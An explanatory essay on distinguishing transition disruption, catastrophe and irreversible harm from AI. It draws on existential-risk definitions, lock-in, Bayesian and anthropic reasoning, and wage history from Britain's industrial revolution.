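# Disruption, catastrophe and irreversible harm in the transition to AI: what past transitions show

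## What separates disruption from catastrophe and from irreversible harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through offices, hospitals, courts and armies, and almost everyone expects some workers to lose jobs, some systems to fail and some institutions to weaken as societies adapt. Some people see early harm of this kind as a warning that AI could kill very large numbers of people or do irreversible damage. Others reply that steam power and electricity also caused upheaval, and that societies came through it.

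Some of the disagreement about AI is over the meaning of words. People use "disaster" for a factory closure, a plague and human extinction. Anyone who wants to learn from past transitions has to know which of these each example illustrates.

### From disruption to existential catastrophe

Transition disruption is harm that arises while a society adapts to a new technology and that could in principle end once it has adapted. One example is the wages typists lost while looking for other jobs after word processors put them out of work. Harm can meet this definition even if it never ends, or ends too late to help the people who suffer it.

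A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, whether or not the world later recovers. There is no agreed number for how large the harm must be. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a survey of definitions by Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković used the related term "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale.

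A legislature needs a firmer definition. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The kinds of incident it lists include a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 100 people, so the figure is a political choice. Neither version requires the damage to last, so a chemical release that ruined more than $1 billion worth of property would meet the financial test even if the owners cleaned and rebuilt everything within two years.

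Existential catastrophe is a much narrower idea that covers only human extinction and the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, defining an existential risk as the risk of an event that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later wording refers to "premature" extinction, since every species dies out eventually. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened the definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious way to destroy that potential. In a 2019 talk Ord described two others: a world in ruins, where civilisation has collapsed and can never return, and a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime keeps itself in power indefinitely.

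Ord leaves the exact threshold vague, but he requires that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and that very little remain. An event that permanently destroyed a fifth of that potential would therefore be terrible but not existential.

Fitch used the phrase "transition risk" in an interview with Ord about the book. There it means the danger of an existential catastrophe while humanity goes through some change, which is far graver than transition disruption.

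Ord uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, as quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The event need not look like a disaster. Writing about climate change, Ord places the catastrophe at the time when people's actions all but lock in the outcome, even if the worst effects come much later. He also describes parents who decide not to educate their child: nobody suffers at that moment, but the child's prospects may already have gone. On a fair reading, then, the single event is the point of no return. Kasirzadeh objects that Ord's framing overlooks an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot recover. Ord's usage could perhaps accommodate such a decline if it has a point of no return.

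Defining irreversible harm by its permanence is difficult when recovery is unlikely but possible. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity later escapes, calling the takeover an existential catastrophe seems odd because the loss was not permanent, but so does withholding the name, because people have the same reasons to prevent the takeover as to prevent extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

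The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works this out more exactly. In one of her versions, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is a large fraction; she suggests 90%, or perhaps 50%. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover and nothing after extinction. Suppose also that the regime leaves a 1% chance of full escape and otherwise yields a future worth nothing. The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 1. That loss of 99 exceeds the 90 that α = 90% demands, so the takeover qualifies, even though the best future still possible is worth as much as it ever was. (Greaves leans towards a variant that counts only what an event brings about, because on the simple formula the mere discovery that a regime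 is permanent could qualify as a catastrophe too.)

On this approach, something judged a catastrophe in advance can turn out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this and call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value. This matters when using history as evidence, because historians already know the outcome. A society that recovered may have come close to not recovering, and the recovery alone does not show how close.

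### Severity and reversibility are separate scales

A harm can be enormous but temporary, or trivial but permanent. Discussions of AI often obscure these cases by placing harms on a single scale, from small and fixable to huge and permanent. Kasirzadeh describes roughly this division, in which people treat "social" risks as local, limited and recoverable, and existential risks as global, catastrophic and irreversible. The scale works well enough for harms at its two ends.

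| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | A software fault closes a clinic's booking system for a day | Someone skips a party and never meets the partner they would have met there |
| Severe harm | The Black Death, for Europe as a society | Human extinction |

The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population in five years in the mid-fourteenth century. *Evidence for catastrophic organic changes in the geological record* says that "by any reckoning this ranks as a catastrophe", and Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* puts the toll at perhaps 10% of the world's population. Europe's population nevertheless recovered and grew far beyond its earlier size. The plague killed tens of millions of people, while the threshold in California's law is 50 dead or injured, so two people who both expect an AI "catastrophe" may have very different events in mind.

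The party example comes from Greaves, who adds that even this loss is not strictly final, since the two people might still meet some other way. In graver cases too, "irreversible" nearly always means that a return is extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

Greaves also gives an admittedly unrealistic example at the opposite corner of the table. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, who live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would match that of extinction. A definition of existential catastrophe based on severity alone would therefore include this case, and excluding it requires adding permanence as a condition.

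Some outcomes are hard to classify because their harm is not obvious at first. Ord's "desired dystopias" include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion with the approval of many of its people. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that such a world might arrive without a sudden spike in deaths or economic damage. An observer who measured severity by casualties would therefore consider it trivial. Most of the loss would come in the centuries afterwards, which is a good reason to record how badly people suffered at the time separately from how long the effects lasted.

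### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence explains why some effects last. An outcome is path-dependent if it persists and would have been different had an earlier event gone differently. People may still be able to change it. For example, which side of the road a country drives on depends on how its customs and laws happened to develop, but Sweden switched from left to right in 1967.

Lock-in is a stronger notion: a point after which the range of likely long-run outcomes is much narrower than before. The standard definition comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) In their terms, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if it meets two conditions:

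- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, because far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

They apply the same test to values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before an event, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. The world can still change after a lock-in, and the outcome can be good. For example, an event after which slavery could almost certainly never return would be a lock-in.

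In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the phrase in his title to "lock-in", which suggests a state that society cannot leave. In some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change their minds and reshape society at any time, but they never will.

One definition in *What is lock-in* relies on persistence instead, and counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill finds problems with this definition too. A loose reading of "persist" counts far too much as locked in, while a strict one excludes a society trapped in endless cycles of boom and bust, which keeps changing but only within narrow limits. And since no clear line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind, he concludes that lock-in is a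 large degree of predictable path dependence.

MacAskill's own term applies to an effect that meets three conditions: it could easily not have occurred, it will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good or bad one should expect even the very distant future to be. Even a change that is ten thousand years old has not yet lasted for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of a civilisation that might survive for millions of years. Historical evidence can therefore show plenty of path dependence, but it can almost never prove lock-in on this scale. MacAskill grants that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, and he bases his argument on the new means of control that advanced AI might provide.

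People living through a lock-in may also fail to notice it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still rationally hopes to overthrow it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" differently, to mean a reliance on AI so heavy that people lose skills and can no longer function well without it. Such dependence could do great harm, but it would be lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term only if people could not relearn the skills they had lost.

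### Reversible by when, and for whom

Irreversible harm is harm that no available action can undo for a stated group within a stated timescale. If the group and timescale are not stated, two people can disagree about whether the same event was reversible and both be right.

Whether a change counts as reversible depends on the timescale. In the foreword to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2020*, Achim Steiner, then its head, wrote that four thousand generations could live and die before the carbon dioxide released since the Industrial Revolution leaves the atmosphere. At 25 years to a generation, that is 100,000 years. A geologist might reasonably call the change reversible, but for anyone now alive, or for their great-grandchildren, it is permanent unless somebody finds a practical way to remove the gas. This is why the definition refers to available action.

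Whether a harm is irreversible depends just as much on which group is considered. The Black Death was irreversible for the people it killed, even though Europe recovered. The same applies to milder harms. A woman of 58 who loses her trade and never finds another has suffered a permanent loss, even if unemployment is back at its old level three years later. The national figures can improve because people like her retire or die, and younger people with different training replace them in the statistics.

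A fair comparison between past transitions therefore has to ask the same questions of each one:

- Who suffered, and how badly? Deaths, lost freedom and lost income need separate accounts, since a single total conceals who bore which.
- How long did the harm last? A span of forty years is short in the history of a country and covers most of a working life.
- What recovered? It might be a population, a wage level or a layer of the atmosphere, and it might have come back only in part.
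- What did not recover? This includes the people who died before conditions improved.
- What allowed the reversal, or blocked it? A cheap substitute, a change in the law or money for compensation can make recovery possible, and people who profit from the harm can prevent it. A past recovery is a useful precedent for AI only if whatever made it possible is likely to be there again.

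## Whether near-certain disruption is evidence about catastrophe

How much the strain AI is already causing should raise our estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more often strain appears before a catastrophe than during a painful but ordinary adjustment. A world heading for an AI catastrophe would probably show strain first, but a world going through an ordinary adjustment would show it too. The presence of strain is therefore not enough to conclude that catastrophe is more likely than it looked before, and careful comparison with the past is still needed.

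### What the sight of disruption adds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts this exactly:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The prior is the probability a person gives the hypothesis before taking the observation into account. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves that probability unchanged.

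Suppose someone's prior for an AI catastrophe is 5%, and they think disruption is certain if catastrophe is coming and 95% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Out of 10,000 possible worlds, catastrophe is coming in 500, and all 500 have disruption. Of the other 9,500, 9,025 have it too. Disruption therefore occurs in 9,525 worlds, and catastrophe is coming in 500 of those, so seeing disruption raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 5.25%.

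The 5% is only an illustration, but the change would be small with any other figure too. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of disruption without catastrophe, however closely the two go together. If that chance is 95%, seeing disruption multiplies the odds of catastrophe by at most about 1.05.

Observing disruption can even lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Suppose an abrupt catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, might strike before AI had disrupted much else, so that only 80% of the catastrophic worlds show disruption first. Then 400 catastrophic worlds and 9,025 others show it, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to 4.2%. On these assumptions calm is more worrying than disruption, because 100 catastrophic worlds and 475 others are calm, which makes the probability of catastrophe in a calm world 17%. Calm therefore offers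 little comfort to anyone whose main fear is a sudden event.

A rarer sign is far more informative. Suppose catastrophe is coming in 5% of 10,000 possible worlds, and institutions break down in 60% of those worlds and 10% of the rest. Breakdown then occurs in 300 worlds where catastrophe is coming and 950 where it is not, so observing it should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 5% to 24%. Looking for a breakdown and not finding one should lower the estimate to 2.3%.

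The kind of disruption can be informative even when the fact that disruption occurs is not. Lay-offs are weak evidence because nearly everyone expects them whether AI ends well or badly. It would be stronger evidence if governments repeatedly failed to stop a serious harm that they had identified and had the means to stop, since that is much less common in transitions that go well. The 60% and 10% are invented, though, and no one has real figures. An observer also has to say in advance what would count as breakdown. A worried person could look back on almost any year and find some institutional failure, and a sign chosen that way is nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

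Double counting is another hazard, because a long list of troubles can look like overwhelming evidence when most of them have a single cause. Two independent signs with a ratio of 6 each would raise the 5% to 65%. If the second sign always follows from the first, as unpaid rent follows from lost wages, the figure stays at 24%.

Disruption might also help cause a catastrophe. But someone who already expected the disruption should have included that risk in the original 5%, so its arrival when expected is no reason to raise the estimate.

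### Whether past false alarms show that AI is safe

People who think the danger is exaggerated also take a shortcut when they compare it to past fears. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In a public debate in 2023 he added that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going at 50 km/h. More recently, Rikki Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls history "a helpful guide" to AI and concludes in its subtitle that technology makes lives better. Jennifer Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026), also written for Cato, argues that people found solutions to earlier concerns without having to shut innovation down.

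The fullest recent version is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He begins after the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West came to believe that modern weapons would end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Fears of nuclear annihilation followed after 1945, then fears of overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and an uninhabitably hot planet, and now of AI. Landau-Taylor thinks these scares develop in much the same way. Specialists describe something that really would be ruinous if it went far enough. Some of them then use looser assumptions to vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and campaigners and film-makers repeat the story without the caveats.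 After waiting twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe, the public loses interest.

This argument is better than the one about coffee because it explains why alarms would keep appearing whether or not the danger was real. If the public is nearly as likely to panic over a harmless technology as over a lethal one, the panic has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so, like disruption, it is almost no evidence of either danger or safety. Landau-Taylor himself says that individual predictions need judging "on their technical merits", and he accepts that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918.

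The coffee argument makes a stronger claim than this on weaker evidence. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. Someone arguing that AI is safe could find one just as easily if AI were about to kill everybody, so citing one should not change anyone's mind. Supporting a rule such as "warnings usually come to nothing" would require a fair count of warnings that proved false, warnings that came true, and dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. LeCun's list of groundless fears leaves such cases out because it includes only technologies that turned out fine.

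(The same fault turns up on the other side. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. Those who warn about AI like this story, and it is a fair reply to anyone who declares superhuman AI impossible. It does nothing to show that such AI is likely, or that it would be dangerous.)

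Many of the famous false alarms were also partly right. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed sedition, and revolutionaries did meet and organise in them. Weavers correctly predicted that machines would take their work. Writing and print probably did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. Baldwin was right that bombers would burn cities, as they did in London, Dresden and Tokyo. Palladium puts the Second World War's death toll at around seven percent of Europe's population, and says Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to pass their pre-war populations. In the terms of the previous section, Baldwin correctly foresaw a catastrophe but was wrong that European civilisation would not survive it.

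On this evidence, people who warned of disruption were often right, and people who warned of total ruin have been wrong so far. This record offers some reassurance about ruin, but none to people about to lose a trade. Huddleston's point complicates that reassurance, because a warning was not a mistake if it led people to solve the problem. Landau-Taylor counts the pollution scare among the failed prophecies, but rich countries made industry pay for air scrubbers and lined landfills in the 1970s after years of complaint about smog and poisoned rivers. Counting global warming as a failed prophecy seems premature, since the warming is still going on.

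### What a record of no extinctions is worth

Many inventions have looked as if they might end humanity, and none has. It is fair to count these cases as evidence, but how low should they push the estimated probability that the next such invention will?

Call θ the chance that any one threatening invention causes extinction. The probability that n of them in a row do not is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A common way to express uncertainty about θ is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, that act like imaginary results from before the count began: a failures and b successes. After n real successes and no failures, the average estimate of θ is

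a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 0.5, a standard choice for someone who claims to know very little, this comes to 0.5/(n + 1).

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this formula to a list of historic inventions. He selected those for which he could tell some story ending in something like extinction, and estimated the chance of extinction within fifty years of such an invention. Counting every invention separately gave 0.6%, which corresponds to 81 trials. Grouping inventions into distinct categories gave 5%, or nine trials. For a third estimate, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that have plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed as threatening. That gave 6.3%, or about seven trials. All three estimates use the same record of no extinctions, but they differ by up to tenfold because he counted different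 things as a trial.

The prior matters even more:

| Prior | Estimate before any trials | After 7 safe trials | After 81 safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

In the second and third rows, a and b add up to 1, so updating on the record divides the starting estimate by n + 1, which is 8 in one column and 82 in the other. Two people who start at 50% and 1% will therefore still be fifty times apart after looking at the same history.

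Freitas-Groff is open about this. He warns that the estimates lean heavily on the prior because nobody has ever observed a human extinction, and he suggests treating them as upper bounds, since they start from even odds and ignore everything else people know. He also asks how high the risk could have been without making the record very surprising. The answer is the θ at which n safe trials in a row would happen only 1% of the time:

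θ = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

That is 5.5% for 81 trials and 49% for his lowest count. A record of about seven safe inventions is therefore barely compatible with each of them having had nearly an even chance of killing everyone. Hardly anybody believes the chance was that high, but their reasons come from knowing how the inventions work.

Much of the disagreement over AI is about n, the number of past cases to count. Including coffee, trains and television can push n into the hundreds and make the estimated risk tiny, but these were never serious candidates for killing everyone, so their safety is little evidence about something that might be. Those who think a machine cleverer than people has no precedent will set n to zero, and the formula then returns the prior. The calculation also assumes that every trial carried the same risk and has finished, and nuclear weapons, with their several near misses,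 fit neither assumption very well.

Humanity's long survival before industry is good evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, and deliberately left out human-made dangers. If nature had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. But for nearly all of those years nobody had a technology that could have destroyed the species, so surviving them doesn't test whether humanity can survive AI or the hydrogen bomb.

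The count is zero only for extinction, since the Black Death and the Second World War were catastrophes in the wider sense.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The number of recorded inventions that killed everyone could only be zero, because nobody would have survived to record one. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

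Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, set out the worry in a small model. An enormous disaster, say a volcanic supereruption, has a probability P of happening in some period of the past. If it happens, humans survive with probability Q. There are two ways for anyone to be around today. Either there was no eruption, with probability 1 − P, or there was one and people lived through it, with probability PQ. The probability that a survivor has an eruption in their past is therefore

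PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

which is lower than P whenever some eruptions kill everyone. Ćirković divides P by this figure to get an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", η, which measures how far survivors would underestimate the danger if they read the risk straight off their own history:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

He takes P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and geologists will find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them. They would see a frequency of 1 in 11 when the true chance was 1 in 2, so η is 5.5. The underestimate is larger for deadlier events, and η grows without limit as Q approaches zero. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect and concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers.

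The arithmetic is correct, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is the wrong calculation. People want to infer the risk from the frequency they see, but the arithmetic gives the frequency they would see if they already knew the risk. To infer the risk, they also need to count their own survival as evidence, which the model leaves out.

A simpler case shows why survival counts as evidence. Someone picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. They point it at themselves, pull the trigger and live. They could not have observed any other result, but they should still be 99.9% sure that they picked the safer gun, and swapping would be foolish.

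The same reasoning works for volcanoes. Suppose people have lived through eleven periods, find traces of one eruption, and know that Q is 0.1. They can then compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period: 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2, as Ćirković's correction would suggest.

- Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of about 39% if the chance is 1 in 11 and 0.14% if it is 1 in 2. Survival alone favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1.
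- Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is more typical of the higher risk, by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković noticed.

Together they favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1. An ordinary coin that landed heads once in eleven throws would give exactly the same ratio between those two hypotheses. The two effects cancel in general, because the probability of seeing k survived eruptions in n periods is proportional to

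(PQ)ᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and Q contributes the same factor whatever P is. The best estimate is still k/n. Thomas diagnoses the mistake as base-rate neglect, the error of a doctor who trusts a negative test while forgetting that the patient was almost certain to have the disease.

In his second argument, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the earth from safety and has the same geological record as people on earth. She would have been there to see a fatal eruption, so she should plainly estimate the risk from the record in the usual way. Thomas sees no reason why people on earth shouldn't do the same.

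Whether this settles the matter depends on whether humanity is more like a group chosen because it survived or a group chosen beforehand. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about their diet, because he would have found some centenarians whatever people ate. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence. Believers in the shadow think humanity is like the first group, because in a universe with enough planets someone was bound to survive and ask the question. Thomas thinks the earth is more like the second.

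He concedes that one step of his argument will remain controversial, because it depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that specialists still disagree widely about this. The paper discusses the "doomsday argument", in which a person treats their place in the order of human births as a random draw from all N humans who will ever live. Someone born around number 100 billion would then find a total of 200 billion a thousand times better supported than a total of 200 trillion. Other theorists, including the statistician Radford Neal, reject the factor of 1/N that produces this result, and without it the two totals are equally well supported. Counting all mammals instead of all humans changes the forecast again. An argument whose answer depends so much on who counts as "one of us" is a weak basis for estimating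 risk.

Some writers still defend the anthropic shadow. Alexey Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks it shortens the time the earth is likely to stay habitable by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that the planet may be fragile in ways we can't see from its lucky history, so that a disaster is overdue and quite small human actions could set it off.

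Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about estimating rates from a record, but the dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. If he is right, the clean record of past inventions deserves its full weight, and seven trials lower a 50% prior to about 6%. If he is wrong, the record deserves less weight, perhaps none, which would leave the prior at 50%. The dispute can therefore change the estimate by a factor of up to eight, and the choice of which inventions to count can easily change it by more.

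The dispute also matters much less for events that most people live through. If an event has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and observers have a 99% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.99), η is 1.005, a bias of half a percent. Historians can even study peoples who disappeared, because other people survived to write about them or dig up their towns.

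## British industrialisation: a recovery that took generations

People who expect societies to adapt to AI often point to Britain's industrial revolution, which historians usually date from the 1760s to the 1830s. Britain did adapt, and by 1900 wages were much higher and towns much less deadly. But the average worker may have waited several decades for a substantial pay rise, and many of the people whose trade the machines destroyed never got one.

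### Spinning first, then weaving

Mechanisation began in cotton. Families made cloth at home, spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn on a loom. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and by about 1795 powered versions needed 300.

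Hand spinners rioted in 1779 and then largely stopped protesting, because cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving because it was easy to learn and needed little money to start. The cotton industry grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% by 1811–13, and enslaved workers in the American South increasingly supplied its raw cotton.

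Edmund Cartwright developed a powered loom in 1784, but for decades it was barely faster than a good hand weaver. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, rising to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two improved power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver.

Other trades changed more slowly. Threshing machines took winter work from farm labourers, who rioted between 1830 and 1832. Steam engines added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830, but their coal smoke began a build-up of carbon dioxide that continues today. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) points out that even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers. National averages therefore mix a few trades that machines transformed with many that they barely affected.

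### The handloom weavers

Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver* describes the typical weaver of East Lancashire as an independent craftsman who owned or rented his loom, set his own hours and sometimes ran a small farm. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, some weavers earned as much as 40 shillings a week, by some accounts for four days' work.

Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from about 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at around 120 pence between 1806 and 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory hands to earning less. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income around 1800 could buy 100 pounds of flour, 826 pounds of potatoes or 55 pounds of meat. By the committee's figures, it could buy little more than a third as much in 1818–25.

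According to one set of figures, a family of six near the Lancashire town of Colne could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, which left nearly 47 after rent, loom repairs and similar costs. In 1832 they could earn 12 shillings, which left less than 8 for food, clothes and everything else.

These numbers are uncertain. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their incomes varied widely. Much of the evidence also comes from inquiries that Parliament held in response to weavers' petitions for help, and weavers seeking help had a reason to exaggerate. But Acemoglu and Johnson note that people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline, and historians who disagree about much else in the period accept that it happened.

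The number of weavers kept rising while their pay fell. George Wood, a statistician, compiled these estimates in 1910:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

Before the 1830s, the weavers' hardship would not have shown up in a count of jobs. They still had work, but they did more of it for less money, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

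The historian David Landes thought that many handloom weavers stayed in the trade because they were too stubborn to give up their independence for better-paid but stricter factory work. That was probably true of some, but there were also very few other jobs. In 1820 factories employed 11,000 people in weaving, compared with 240,000 at handlooms, and mill owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Spinning, the obvious alternative, had already been mechanised.

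Weavers fared much worse than spinners mainly because they had fewer jobs to move into nearby in the trade. When machines took over spinning, weaving was still done by hand and needed far more workers than before. No neighbouring trade was nearly as short of labour when machines later took over weaving.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In August of that year, troops violently broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, many of them angry about weavers' wages. Two years later, Ricardo added a chapter to his main book to say that he had changed his mind about machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably influenced him, though nobody has found a statement in which he says so. To explain how machinery can reduce the demand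 for labour, they distinguish output per worker from the value of hiring one more worker. A power loom greatly increased output per worker, but an employer who could put a boy in charge of two looms had less use for another skilled man.

### Engels' pause

The weavers were one trade, and a few hundred thousand people could do badly while everyone else did well. Friedrich Engels claimed something broader in 1845, that industrialists were growing rich while the mass of workers gained nothing. The economic historian Robert Allen largely agrees with him about the first half of the nineteenth century. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the real wage, which is what a wage will buy once prices are taken into account:

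| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Wages grew more slowly than output per worker in the first sixty years and faster in the next sixty. Allen explains both periods with a single model, in which the main factor is capital, meaning mills, machines, houses and roads.

New inventions increased the need for capital. Employers could not easily use extra workers instead, since a spinning mill needs machines and the people who move to a town to work in it need housing. Allen estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10% change in their relative cost changed the ratio in which the economy used them by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and this raised profits. By his figures, the rate of profit rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more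 than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits' share of national income doubled.

Those profits paid for more capital. Household budgets from the time suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen has all investment come from the owners of businesses and land:

I = (0.196 × φK + 0.138 × φT) × Y

I is investment, Y is national income, and φK and φT are the shares of income that go to profits and land rents. The numbers mean that capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landlords about a seventh. If profits and rents each take 20% of national income, the country invests 6.7% of it. If profits take 42% and rents 10%, roughly Allen's figures for 1850, it invests 9.6%. Around the middle of the century, the capital stock had grown enough to match the new technology, and from then on higher productivity led to higher wages.

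Allen also ran the model without some of the historical changes. Without faster technical progress, there was no growth to share, and inequality did not change. Without population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many extra workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population cannot be the whole explanation either.

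This neat account is fairly hopeful, because the high profits that held workers back also paid for their later gains. Allen set the model's parameters using the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so its match with those two dates is little evidence that it is right. The model also gets the timing in between about right, which is better evidence, but only if the shares themselves are right.

### The rival wage series

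How much wages grew between 1780 and 1840 depends heavily on whose figures one uses. Crafts sets out the main estimates:

| Series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

The 12% real wage growth in Allen's headline comparison is Charles Feinstein's figure. Allen's own series, which combines Feinstein's money wages with a different price index, shows 18%. Crafts also recalculates the growth in output per worker from the sources Allen used and gets 39% instead of 46%. The gap that made Engels' pause famous therefore shrinks from 46% against 12% to 39% against 18%, but it is still large.

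Gregory Clark and Feinstein mostly agree about money wages but disagree about prices, particularly after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51% from then until 1851, while Feinstein estimates 21% and Allen 25%. Some of the difference arose because Clark at first assumed that bread and flour took 18.5% of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein put them at about 30%. Clark has since moved close to Feinstein's weighting, but he still uses his own price series for bread and other foods, which Allen thinks are worse than the ones they replaced. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen.

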